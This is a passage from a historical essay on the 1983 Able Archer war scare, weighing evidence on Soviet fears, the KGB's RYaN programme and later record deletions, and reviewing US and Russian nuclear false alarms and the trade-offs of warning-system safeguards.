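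The spiral could also have stopped at any point, as it did when Minter kept his forces at their existing alert level. Something else would probably have had to go wrong at the same time for the Soviet Union to misread American actions badly enough to attack. The Strategist, summarising the PFIAB report, mentions a series of ill-timed coincidences or faulty intelligence as possible causes. A real American alert during a simulated nuclear war could have been one such coincidence.

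### Judgement, luck or ordinary caution?

Much of what Perroots did was ordinary caution. Leaving the alert level alone was the default, and he could have changed his advice the next day if the news got worse. Waiting carried a risk, because American aircraft would have been less ready if the Soviet alert had been the start of an attack. But the Soviet alert covered only part of the air force, nobody had seen a large build-up on the ground, and there was no political crisis that could have led to war.

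US officers showed restraint in Japan as well as at Ramstein that autumn. Morra, who was serving in Japan, says that two days after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner in September, two MiG-23s had orders to shoot down a US Navy reconnaissance plane near the crash site. General Charles Donnelly, who commanded US forces in Japan, sent four F-15s to intercept them but told the pilots not to fire without his specific order. He called the fighters back once the Navy plane had escaped. Asked why he had not engaged, he replied, "I don't think I'll start World War III this afternoon."

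If Morra's account is accurate, a second American general also chose not to escalate, so the restraint in Europe may have depended less on one man's exceptional wisdom than some accounts suggest. But in the same account, Donnelly did send armed fighters towards Soviet aircraft when he saw a clear threat. Minter might have seen one too if he had had better information about the nuclear preparations in Poland.

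Perroots reasoned soundly from the evidence he had, but the most alarming report took a month to arrive. He was unsure what he would have advised had it come sooner, which is the strongest reason to credit the outcome partly to luck, and not only to his judgement.

### Would better information have been safer?

More information would not necessarily have made the outcome safer. It would probably have been most dangerous to know exactly what Soviet forces were doing without knowing why. If the report on Poland had arrived by itself on 5 November, it would have strengthened the case for an American alert. A well-supported assessment alongside it that Soviet commanders feared an attack under cover of the exercise would have strengthened the case for doing nothing provocative, and perhaps for cutting the exercise short or reassuring Moscow.

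Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear policy, suspects that there was a real war scare but argues that it happened only on the Soviet side. He writes in *Unfriendly Exchange* (2026) that it is unclear whether "Soviet paranoia or American obtuseness" was the greater danger. In the first week of November 1983, American obtuseness helped in one way, because commanders who did not see the full Soviet alert did not respond to it. But ignorance was not a good safeguard, because it also meant that NATO carried on to its simulated nuclear strikes without knowing that Soviet crews in Poland had been preparing real nuclear weapons.

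Perroots's change at Börfink meant that analysts there could learn of a similar alert sooner, but it did not help them explain one. He and the CIA officials agreed that commanders needed timely assessments of Soviet intentions from Washington to do that, and the officials described the problem as "continuous".

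## Did Soviet leaders believe an attack was coming?

Some Soviet leaders probably feared an American first strike, and some of their commanders were probably worried about Able Archer 83 itself. There is little evidence that the leaders thought an attack was imminent that week, and none that they decided to strike first. Historians who disagree about whether the "war scare" was real are often arguing about different claims. People in Moscow may have been afraid without the Soviet government ever coming close to starting a war.

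| Claim | Main evidence for it | Main evidence against it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders feared a US first strike in general | Secret speeches and orders to the KGB from 1981 onwards | Andropov's private remark that Washington was not willing to start a war | Probably true of Andropov and some marshals |
| The military worried about this exercise | The air alert of 2 November and a General Staff article of February 1984 | Officers' later statements that the exercise was routine | Probably true, but nobody knows how worried they were |
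| Leaders thought an attack was imminent | Recollections of two spies, Oleg Gordievsky and Rainer Rupp | Politburo records, memoirs and interviews | Probably false |
| Leaders prepared to pre-empt | Some air units readied nuclear weapons | No known order or discussion among the leaders | Unsupported, though some units may have prepared for it |

### Andropov's orders to the KGB

The evidence for a general fear of attack comes largely from secret Soviet documents. In March 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that international tension was more acute than at any time since the Second World War. He said that a nuclear attacker would try to disable as many vital installations as possible in one strike, so the side that knew more about its enemy's preparations would gain the advantage "long before the missiles hit the target". In May he again ordered the KGB to watch for a nuclear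 strike, this time with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in the audience.

Gordievsky described the May speech in print long before historians had a document to confirm it. The National Security Archive published the text in 2018 from the KGB's files in Ukraine. The text supports his reliability on KGB matters, although it does not use the name RYaN. Andropov's successor at the KGB, Viktor Chebrikov, repeated the order in 1983 and in September 1984. The order stayed the same for more than three years, which suggests a lasting concern rather than a reaction to one exercise.

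But every intelligence service watches for attacks, so an order to do so does not prove that the person giving it expects one. Andropov's other statements are ambiguous evidence. He warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman in June 1983 that war could come "through miscalculation", and he told Vogel that a drunken American sergeant might have his finger on the button. Those remarks express a fear of accidental war, whereas pre-emption only makes sense against an enemy who has decided to attack.

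Both sides in the dispute cite the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. The Archive quotes his view that Andropov was the "probable exception" among the Soviet leaders he served, the only one who might have believed an attack could come at any moment. Miles cites Dobrynin's conclusion that Soviet policymakers never expected an American surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. The two passages are compatible if Andropov was more worried than his colleagues.

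The PFIAB report adds evidence from outside the KGB. According to the summary by Jones and colleagues, from 1981 the Soviet Union called up more reservists, lengthened tours of duty and switched some factories from tractors to tanks. The army also stopped helping with the harvest, a step it had last taken before the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia. Party officials reportedly read out a letter from Andropov at closed meetings, declaring that the motherland was in danger. These steps were expensive, so they were probably more than propaganda. However, converting tractor factories would help in a long war or an arms race but do little against a surprise attack expected within days.

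### How RYaN was meant to work

RYaN stands for *raketno-yadernoye napadenie*, Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Its premise was that a government preparing for nuclear war would have to change its peacetime routines, and that spies could notice the changes. In February 1983 the KGB sent its station chiefs seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones, some due by June or September. Officers had to find out where Western leaders would go in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. They also had to report at least every two weeks on the institutions that would take part in a nuclear war.

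Miles describes an East German list from November 1984 that divided the signs of a coming attack into political and military, intelligence, civil defence and economic ones. Spies were to look for unusually full car parks at government buildings and officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls. Other signs were extra maintenance on intercontinental missiles, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to evacuate their collections.

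A warning sign is useful only if it is much more likely before an attack than in peacetime. Missile depots and military communications might have passed that test, as the National Security Archive notes, but many of the other signs would not. A long list makes the problem worse, and RYaN eventually had 292 indicators. Suppose each had a 5% chance of appearing in any two weeks for an innocent reason, independently of the others. Two peaceful weeks would then produce about fifteen warning signs on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3 in 10 million. Analysts would need to know the normal number of signs to tell whether fifteen was alarming.

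Gordievsky recalled that KGB stations had to report alarming information even if their officers did not believe it, which kept officers from filtering out innocent signs. An officer in London might know why a ministry's lights were on late, but still had to report it. If several stations did this, analysts in Moscow could mistake the reports for independent confirmation, although every station was following the same instructions. The PFIAB report described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which anxious leaders asked for more reports, which made them more anxious.

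In its directive, the KGB said RYaN should lengthen the "period of anticipation" that the Soviet Union needed to take "retaliatory measures". The National Security Archive interprets this as time to launch a pre-emptive strike. That reading is possible, given how Soviet exercises ran, but a government could also use extra warning to disperse its forces or move its leaders to shelter.

### The computer model

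The PFIAB report also describes a Soviet computer model meant to help determine whether and when the United States would attack. Military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 military, political and economic factors, including indicators that agents reported from abroad, and weighted each one by importance. By 1984, the model put Soviet power at only 45% of American power.

In a simple model of this type, a country's score is the sum of each factor multiplied by its weight:

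score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *x* is the value of a factor, *w* is its weight and *n* is the number of factors. Dividing the Soviet score by the American one gives a ratio such as 45%. The specialists had to choose the weights, and different weights would have given a different ratio from the same facts. No published source gives the weights they used.

The 45% figure measured relative strength, not preparations for an attack. To infer from it that an attack was likely, the KGB would have had to assume that the United States became more likely to strike as its lead grew. Jones and colleagues think the Board's new information on RYaN probably came from Gordievsky, so it may not independently confirm his account.

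### Was RYaN working in 1983?

Miles argues that RYaN could not have set off a war scare in November 1983 because it was still a research project. He bases this on records from former Warsaw Pact countries, particularly those of the Stasi, the East German security service. RYaN belonged to a KGB research institute rather than an operational department. Until early 1985 officials usually called it a "problem" to be solved. In October 1983 Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".

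The services were still arguing about which signs to measure. The Stasi's chief, Erich Mielke, found the proposed list too narrow, and the 292 indicators were not final until 1986. Many officials also doubted that computers could warn of an attack. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". Even Gordievsky said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

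This is strong evidence that Soviet leaders would not have started a war because of RYaN, but weaker evidence that RYaN had no effect on them. Although the computer system was unfinished, KGB stations had been under orders to send regular reports since February 1983, and those reports could worry readers even before anyone had worked out how to score them. The armed forces were also listening to NATO's communications directly, so they did not need RYaN to know that a nuclear exercise was under way.

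### Gordievsky's telegram and Rupp's answer

The claim that Moscow connected Able Archer with an imminent attack depends heavily on Gordievsky's account. In a 1990 book with the historian Christopher Andrew, he recalled an urgent telegram that reached the KGB's London station on 8 or 9 November. It wrongly reported that American forces had gone on alert, and gave as one possible explanation that the countdown to a first strike had begun under cover of the exercise.

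Nobody has found this telegram, and Miles notes that KGB officers in Washington at the time did not remember it. Documents that Gordievsky smuggled out confirm that RYaN existed, but none of them links it to Able Archer. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the first deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, called Gordievsky's claims "self-serving falsifications" and said the General Staff would not have shared its secrets with a KGB officer bound for a Western embassy. The historian Mark Kramer, who describes the episode as a "non-crisis", suggests that KGB agents passed on unfounded rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misinterpreted them.

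Some of these objections are weaker than they look. The missing telegram means little, because the KGB's archives have never been generally open. Akhromeyev's point would matter more if Gordievsky had claimed to know the General Staff's plans, but Gordievsky knew nothing of the air alert. The evidence for that alert comes from American intercepts, not from Gordievsky.

Even so, the telegram does not show that Soviet leaders expected an attack. Gordievsky said it mentioned a countdown only as a possibility. His biographer Ben Macintyre quotes him as saying that the exercise was a sign of growing paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern".

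KGB headquarters sent a better-documented telegram to its London station on 5 November, which Nate Jones quotes in his 2016 book *Able Archer 83*. In it, headquarters estimated that only seven to ten days might pass between a preliminary Western decision to attack and the order to strike. The National Security Archive points out that some features of the exercise matched the signs of attack the KGB was looking for in Britain. But the telegram was a reply to a request from the London station, so it does not show that headquarters had just become alarmed.

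The testimony of Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, also supports both sides. Rupp said his handlers contacted him on 9 November to ask whether NATO was preparing a nuclear attack, and that he could see no sign of it. In 2015 he added that the Soviets had been "completely convinced" that the exercise was a cover for a real strike. Miles considers Rupp's reassuring report one reason the East Germans stayed calm.

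Historians can confirm only part of Rupp's story, which credits him with helping to prevent a war. If his handlers did ask the question, someone in the East was worried enough to want an answer, but people who were completely convinced that an attack was coming would have had little reason to ask. The surviving files may also be biased in favor of agents like him. The historian Vojtech Mastny, who himself doubts that war was close, points out that the Stasi shredded many documents in late 1989 but kept those that made its agents look competent or peace-loving.

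### Were the generals worried?

On 19 November 1983, eight days after the exercise ended, Ustinov wrote in *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for aggression. He had an obvious propaganda motive, since he was writing for the public shortly before the first Pershing II missiles arrived.

In February 1984, Levadov's review of NATO's 1983 exercises in the General Staff's journal opened with Ustinov's warning. Levadov agreed that it had been "difficult to catch the difference" between training and real preparations. The review is better evidence than Ustinov's article because the journal was confidential and its readers were Soviet officers. But officers had good reason to agree with their minister in print, and Levadov was discussing the whole year's exercises, not just Able Archer. His saying that exercises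 resembled real preparations also doesn't show that anyone believed at the time that an attack was coming.

In an interview cited by the National Security Archive, Viktor Yesin, then an officer in the Soviet missile forces, said that his unit and others went on "combat alert" during the exercise. He said that Marshal Ogarkov and the head of the missile forces monitored the exercise constantly. In another interview, cited by Miles, Yesin said that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and was not really planning a nuclear strike. Together, the interviews describe commanders who thought an attack unlikely but were unwilling to rule it out.

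Other officers were more dismissive. Vladlen Smirnov, the deputy head of intelligence for the Soviet Northern Fleet, called it "just a typical exercise". General Andrian Danilevich, an adviser on nuclear doctrine, vividly remembered the tension of 1983 but denied that there had ever been a "war scare". According to Geli Batenin of the General Staff, Soviet listeners monitored an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear-release network and believed they would recognise a real order. If he was right, they had a way to tell the exercise from an attack, although changes to NATO's message formats that year may have made them less sure.

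Interviewers may have missed some memories by asking about Able Archer 83 by name. Akhromeyev told the *Washington Post* that he did not remember it, but that the wider Autumn Forge 83 series and Reforger 83 had been NATO's most dangerous exercises. He said he had never thought war was imminent, but in 1983 he had believed that the United States might start one.

### What did the alert mean?

Miles accepts that some Soviet forces raised their readiness, but he interprets this as routine signalling, in which the Warsaw Pact showed that it was ready to fight, as NATO had done. Some crews at intercontinental missile bases also went on higher alert and practised launches. But one of their officers recalled that they were told to expect a greater risk of attack because of the November holiday, not because of Able Archer.

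Precaution explains some of the alert better than signalling does. A signal works only if the other side receives it, but the Soviet air force secretly ordered its pilots to stop flying, and the Americans learned of the nuclear preparations in Poland a month late. The visible parts of the alert, such as armed fighters that American reconnaissance could photograph, may have served both purposes.

Miles also argues that the alert ended on 9 November, the day NATO simulated its first nuclear strikes, and that frightened commanders would hardly have relaxed when a real attack was most likely. This argument is strong if the date is right. But according to the PFIAB report, the halt in flying continued until 10 November and the alert ended by the 11th, and American photographs from about the 9th still showed armed fighters. If the Board's dates are right, Soviet air units stayed ready through the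 first simulated strikes and stood down as the exercise finished, as they would have done if they were guarding against it.

### What did Western intelligence conclude?

The May 1984 estimate remains the clearest official statement that there was no real scare. It judged that Moscow was displaying its military power as part of a longer political struggle. Fritz Ermarth, the intelligence officer who drafted it, later said that the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans".

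The estimate seems to have been right about whether Soviet leaders thought an attack was imminent, but it went further than the evidence allowed. In June 1984, a month after it appeared, William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a memorandum describing "a rather stunning array of indicators". Casey wrote that they gave Soviet expressions of concern some genuineness. The PFIAB report later called the estimate's judgements "overconfident". The Board wrote that it was a grave error to assume that because Americans knew the United States would not start a war, Soviet leaders knew it too.

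British intelligence took the Soviet reaction more seriously than Washington did, at least at first. A British report from 1984, now partly declassified, mentions the Soviet alert and "alleged concern about a surprise NATO attack". The word "alleged" suggests some doubt about that concern. When the British ambassador raised the danger with the State Department, the department's intelligence bureau prepared a sceptical response meant to discourage the British. Some Americans suspected London of using the issue to get Reagan to tone down his rhetoric and delay the new missiles.

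Jones considers a second British report, *The Detection of Soviet Preparations for War Against NATO*, a key document, but it is still secret. Miles cites Gordon Barrass, who served on the committee responsible for British assessments, as saying that its report took an even calmer view than the American studies. Neither side can use the report as evidence until other historians can read it.

The PFIAB report makes the strongest Western case that there was a scare. The Board had access to American intelligence files and conducted more than 75 interviews. It wrote that there was "little doubt in our minds that the Soviets were genuinely worried". The Board was much less certain how worried they were, writing that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was a cover for an attack, but that the depth of that concern was "difficult to gauge".

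Popular accounts often drop these qualifications. The Board wrote that the United States "may have inadvertently" put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger, and a book review on the CIA's website criticises the historian Taylor Downing for ignoring the word "may". Miles also objects that the Board relied on Western sources, which can show that American officials thought the Soviets were afraid, but not whether those officials were right. This is a fair criticism of the Board's views on what Soviet leaders believed, but it applies less to the intercepted orders, which are evidence of what Soviet commanders told their units to do.

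### The silence of the Politburo

If Soviet leaders had expected a nuclear attack in November 1983, they should have left some trace of it. Miles reports that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, met on 15 November, four days after the exercise ended, and discussed only domestic matters. By contrast, it had held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner was shot down. On 24 November it discussed mostly domestic issues, but also decided that Soviet forces should not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into their airspace. It is hard to imagine leaders who had just feared an attack making that decision.

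Memoirs also suggest that Able Archer did not alarm Soviet leaders. Miles lists more than twenty Russian memoirs and histories that do not mention the exercise. Kryuchkov considered the shooting down of the Korean airliner the most dangerous episode of the decade. Georgy Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, said twice that the exercise had never come to his attention, and Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said it had never come before the Politburo.

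Those who think the war scare was real, including Jones, reply that the important conversations could have taken place at Andropov's bedside. Some Politburo records are also still secret. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits, and that the officials who deny a scare were close enough to the top to have heard of one.

Miles makes the stronger case, though not a conclusive one. Bodyguards might not know what was said during an ordinary visit or over a secure telephone. His witnesses do not include Andropov, Ustinov or Ogarkov, the three men Podvig thinks a launch decision required. Soviet officers may also have been reluctant to admit to fear or misjudgement. But a scare at the top could have left no trace only if every surviving participant forgot it or kept quiet, even after the Soviet Union collapsed, when such a story would have attracted great interest.

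Warsaw Pact records also suggest calm, although some are weaker evidence than they first appear. Heinz Hoffmann, the East German defence minister, wrote that the exercise would follow the usual pattern, but that was in September, before it began. An East German analysis describes the nuclear scenario as a training device, but its title names another NATO exercise, Wintex/Cimex 83. Miles explains that Eastern analysts treated the two exercises together. The most useful record is a Czechoslovak military intelligence report from 1984, which covers Able Archer in little more than a page and shows no alarm. However, it gives only the Czechoslovak view, and the Soviet Union did not share everything with its allies.

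### Did anyone prepare to strike first?

The PFIAB report contains the strongest official statement on pre-emption. The Board wrote that some Soviet forces seemed to be preparing to "preempt or counterattack" if NATO used the exercise to hide a real strike. Preparations for these two very different actions look much the same. An armed fighter-bomber on thirty minutes' notice could take off before or after a NATO strike, depending on its commanders' orders, and there is no known order to strike first.

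Miles concludes from the available documents that Soviet-bloc policymakers did not consider a pre-emptive strike. Soviet doctrine required the political leadership to approve one, so the lack of any known Politburo discussion supports his conclusion. The National Security Archive disagrees with him on almost everything else, but it accepts that there is "no evidence" that a Soviet nuclear launch was imminent. It argues that the confrontation raised the risk of war through miscalculation.

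The two sides are therefore closer than the titles of their work suggest. Miles does not deny that tension was high or that some forces went on alert, and the Archive does not claim that Moscow was about to attack. Jones has sometimes gone further. In a 2017 Slate article with J. Peter Scoblic, he wrote that Moscow "mistook a NATO war game" for the start of a real attack, a claim the evidence does not support. In his book he argues more cautiously that Moscow feared the exercise "could potentially be" one.

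The danger may have been greater further down the chain of command. Soviet field commanders did not have the authority to use nuclear weapons, but some may have been physically able to use those under their control. An air crew with a nuclear bomb on the airfield could have had an accident, misread a NATO flight or misunderstood an order, regardless of what Andropov, who was in hospital, believed. Politburo minutes would contain no advance sign of this risk. There is no evidence that any such incident came close to happening in November 1983, but historians have looked for it much less than for signs of panic in the Kremlin.

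Officials can also be sincerely frightened without preparing to attack. Lewis compares 1983 with the autumn of 2022, when some members of the Biden administration reportedly thought there was a 50–50 chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Russia did not use them, but that does not prove that nobody in Washington was afraid.

### Was Able Archer a good test of nuclear stability?

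Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's main finding but warns against treating 1983 as evidence that nuclear deterrence is stable, even if the two superpowers got through a very tense year without either expecting an attack. He asks how much "kindling" there was in 1983, meaning the tension that a crisis could have ignited, and how powerful a "match" the exercise was.

Miles's own evidence suggests that Able Archer 83 was a weak test of how Soviet leaders would react to a surprise, because it was a familiar annual exercise. Even if they were calm about it, they might have reacted differently to a real American alert during the exercise. Torigian suggests that Petrov's false alarm may be a better test, because Soviet officers saw what looked like an actual attack.

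Miles also argues that officers who expected an American attack would have challenged Petrov's verdict that the missile warning was false, but the General Staff accepted it at once. This supports the view that commanders thought a surprise attack unlikely in late September. The episode is weaker evidence of what they believed in November, when NATO was rehearsing nuclear war and Soviet aircraft were already on alert.

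### Records released, withheld and deleted

The most important recent evidence, the Perroots memorandum and the CIA's reply, became public in February 2021, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021). Miles had published his article the year before. The memorandum does not refute his account of the Politburo, but its evidence of nuclear preparations in Poland makes it harder to accept his description of the alert as ordinary counter-signalling.

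The official history volume containing both documents later disappeared from the State Department's website. It reappeared in January 2025 without the 15 pages that held them, according to Reader Supported News' *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, a repost of Jones's *Washington Post* article. The deletion, which Jones reported in November 2025, was the first known case of the department removing records from this series after declassifying and publishing them.

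A State Department official told the *Post* that two courts had upheld the CIA's decision to withhold the document. But those rulings concerned the National Security Archive's request for the original memorandum. The Archive notes that the appeals court wrote nothing about removing the published version, and that the department also deleted records outside the case. The trial judge had found that the CIA "was not properly involved" in the disclosure, although the volume's editors had thanked its staff for arranging access to CIA records.

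Alongside the deleted pages, the Archive published *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of Nuclear Initiation*, the CIA study that had found a Soviet bias towards pre-emption. It includes a heavily censored half-page on the war scare of 1981–85. The CIA's analysts had access to secret Warsaw Pact writings and probably to Gordievsky's reports, but they wrote that they did not know how far parts of the Soviet security establishment had created or used the scare for their own ends, or how far it was "a real fear of imminent nuclear war".

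No major new record seems to have appeared in 2026. In March, the newest release in the National Security Archive's *The Able Archer 83 Sourcebook*, an online collection of more than 1,000 pages, was still the November 2025 release. The journalist Michael Dobbs published a new history, *The Six Minute War*, in the autumn. Lewis praises it in his review but notes that Dobbs spends little time on the scholars who doubt there was a scare.

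The records most likely to settle the question are in Moscow. The General Staff's orders for the alert of 2 November could show whether commanders saw it as a drill, a signal or a defence against a possible attack. KGB files could show whether Gordievsky's telegram existed and who approved it. Russia is unlikely to release either set of records soon, partly because they may describe intelligence and nuclear command methods that it still uses.

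## How can a warning system avoid depending on one person?

A warning system depends less on one person if several people can check evidence from different sources and the government can safely wait for their answer. American records are the best source on such checks, because the US government investigated its own false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and later released many of the papers, while the Soviet files on Petrov's alarm are still closed.

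The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado, received data from all the US warning satellites and radars. It sent its analysis to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

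When something looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts joined a conference call. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of call. A missile display conference involved the duty officers, a threat assessment conference added senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980 the officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms reached the threat assessment level, and none went higher. Two of the four began with real objects in the sky, and the other two, in November 1979 and June 1980, began inside NORAD's computers.

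### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The data came from a test scenario, and the computers automatically passed it on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described what happened next in a secret report to President Carter. The report is attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a memorandum that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received from his military assistant, William Odom.

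Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from some of the sensors. The screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected no missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches. Brown says the officers judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it includes the time up to NORAD's formal assessment.

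In those few minutes the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference and ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, also took off without the president on board. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown, however, told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gave NATO allies the same account. The telegram was meant to reassure the allies, but Brown was writing privately to the president and admitted other mistakes, so his account is more likely to be right than Kimball's.

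The cause of the NORAD false alarm is uncertain, though many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blame a technician who loaded a training tape. According to the Space Force, engineers had planned to test new warning software on an off-line backup system, but the simulated attack somehow crossed over to the live one. NORAD's commander, Lieutenant General James Hartinger, reported in 1980 that his staff could not reproduce the failure. In his letter, which the National Security Archive has published, he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

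The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), he was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about the warning at the time.

### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began turning some of the zeros into twos. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the timeline from official papers that disagree in places.

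| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
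| 24 | The Pentagon raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32–33 | The conference ends, then SAC's alert |

Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the posts had recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and the screens at different posts showed different attacks. At one point a screen showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

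It still took half an hour to end the alarm. NORAD's staff could not see the false numbers because the data reached their screens by another route, as Brown explained to Carter in the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980). When SAC phoned to ask about the missiles, NORAD could only reply that it had no sign of them.

The decision to call a threat assessment conference is hard to explain. Hart and Goldwater accepted that the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this explanation "way too generous", because NORAD had judged the information false nine minutes earlier.

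NORAD then tried to find the fault by running its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, but it did so on the live system. The error came back on 6 June, and the software filter engineers had installed to catch it failed. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although its officers now had good reason to distrust the display. The Pentagon's conference ended four minutes after the first false number appeared, and SAC's alert lasted another thirteen minutes.

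Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called again to say it was a false alarm. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but June 1980 is more likely. Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., while the alarm of 3 June began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, which fits Kimball's June date for the call. If Gates's account is accurate, the false alarm came much closer to reaching the president than the official conference records suggest.

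### January 1995: the Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. On Russian early-warning radar it resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Russian officers had studied whether a single missile exploding at high altitude could blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews.

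The crews tracked the rocket and established within minutes that it was heading away from Russia, towards Spitsbergen. Most of the Western and Russian accounts collected in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) agree on this, but they disagree about how far the alarm travelled. President Boris Yeltsin announced afterwards that he had used his Cheget terminal, the "nuclear briefcase", for the first time. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the system activated the briefcase automatically but that the alert reportedly did not reach the missile crews. Podvig thinks the alarm probably got no further than the command centre of the early-warning army, and he finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day.

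Russia does not seem to have published an official inquiry, and several people had reasons to exaggerate the incident. The war in Chechnya had damaged the army's reputation, and the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. The officers who ran the warning system were also trying to avoid a takeover by the missile forces. Podvig's version is therefore more convincing than the one from Peter Pry, a former CIA officer who called the incident the "single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age".

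### What does each safeguard cost?

Officers ended the American alarms by comparing the warnings with what the sensors were detecting. US designers required independent confirmation from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines, and from radars, which detect the missile itself. A single natural cause is unlikely to produce a false alarm in both. In 1960, radar echoes from the Moon set off a false warning of a missile attack at a station in Greenland. Those echoes would not have affected an infrared satellite.

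Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning takes time. The older American radars, much like the Soviet ones, gave about 15 minutes' warning of intercontinental missiles, according to the National Security Archive's figures, so waiting for them used up roughly half the time that the satellites provided. If a submarine fires from close to the coast, there may be almost no time left. When a radar wrongly reported a launch off Oregon on 3 October 1979, Odom wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

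The two kinds of data also have to stay separate until they reach the people who judge them. In June 1980 the sensors worked properly, but the equipment that passed on NORAD's results was faulty. SAC could check the supposed submarine missiles against its own feed from the satellites and coastal radars. But data from the northern radars went only to NORAD, so when the display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, SAC had no radar data of its own to check them against. Before the June alarms, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Afterward, he normally had to compare NORAD's warning with the data SAC received directly from the sensors first.

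Even two perfect sensors cannot show why a missile was launched. In 1995 the radar correctly detected a rocket launch, and an infrared satellite watching Norway would have detected it too. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands for training, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. In such cases officers need to track the missile for longer or have advance notice of the launch.

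Conferences bring together people who are looking at different screens, which helps when the screens disagree, as they did in June 1980. But a higher-level conference also triggers precautions. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, puts the take-off shortly before the final assessment. In either case, the aircraft took off because the procedure required it, although the officers on the call no longer believed in the attack. A conference therefore needs someone with clear authority to end it early.

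A two-person rule requires two people to act together before anything irreversible can happen. In an American Minuteman launch centre, for example, two officers had to turn separate keys at the same time. The rule is a good defence against one disloyal or unstable officer, but it does much less against a false warning, because both people see the same information and follow the same checklist. It could even do harm if two officers had to agree to reject an alarm, since one frightened officer could keep the alarm going.

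Officers also need the authority to declare a fault without being punished. Petrov's reprimand is unlikely to have encouraged the next duty officer to reject an alarm. Podvig suggests that American checklists in 1980 should have let officers declare that they did not trust the equipment and did not know why it was malfunctioning. But an officer who can easily dismiss an alarm may dismiss a real one, especially after many false ones. Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent this. One compromise would let an officer declare a fault at once while a team at another site keeps checking.

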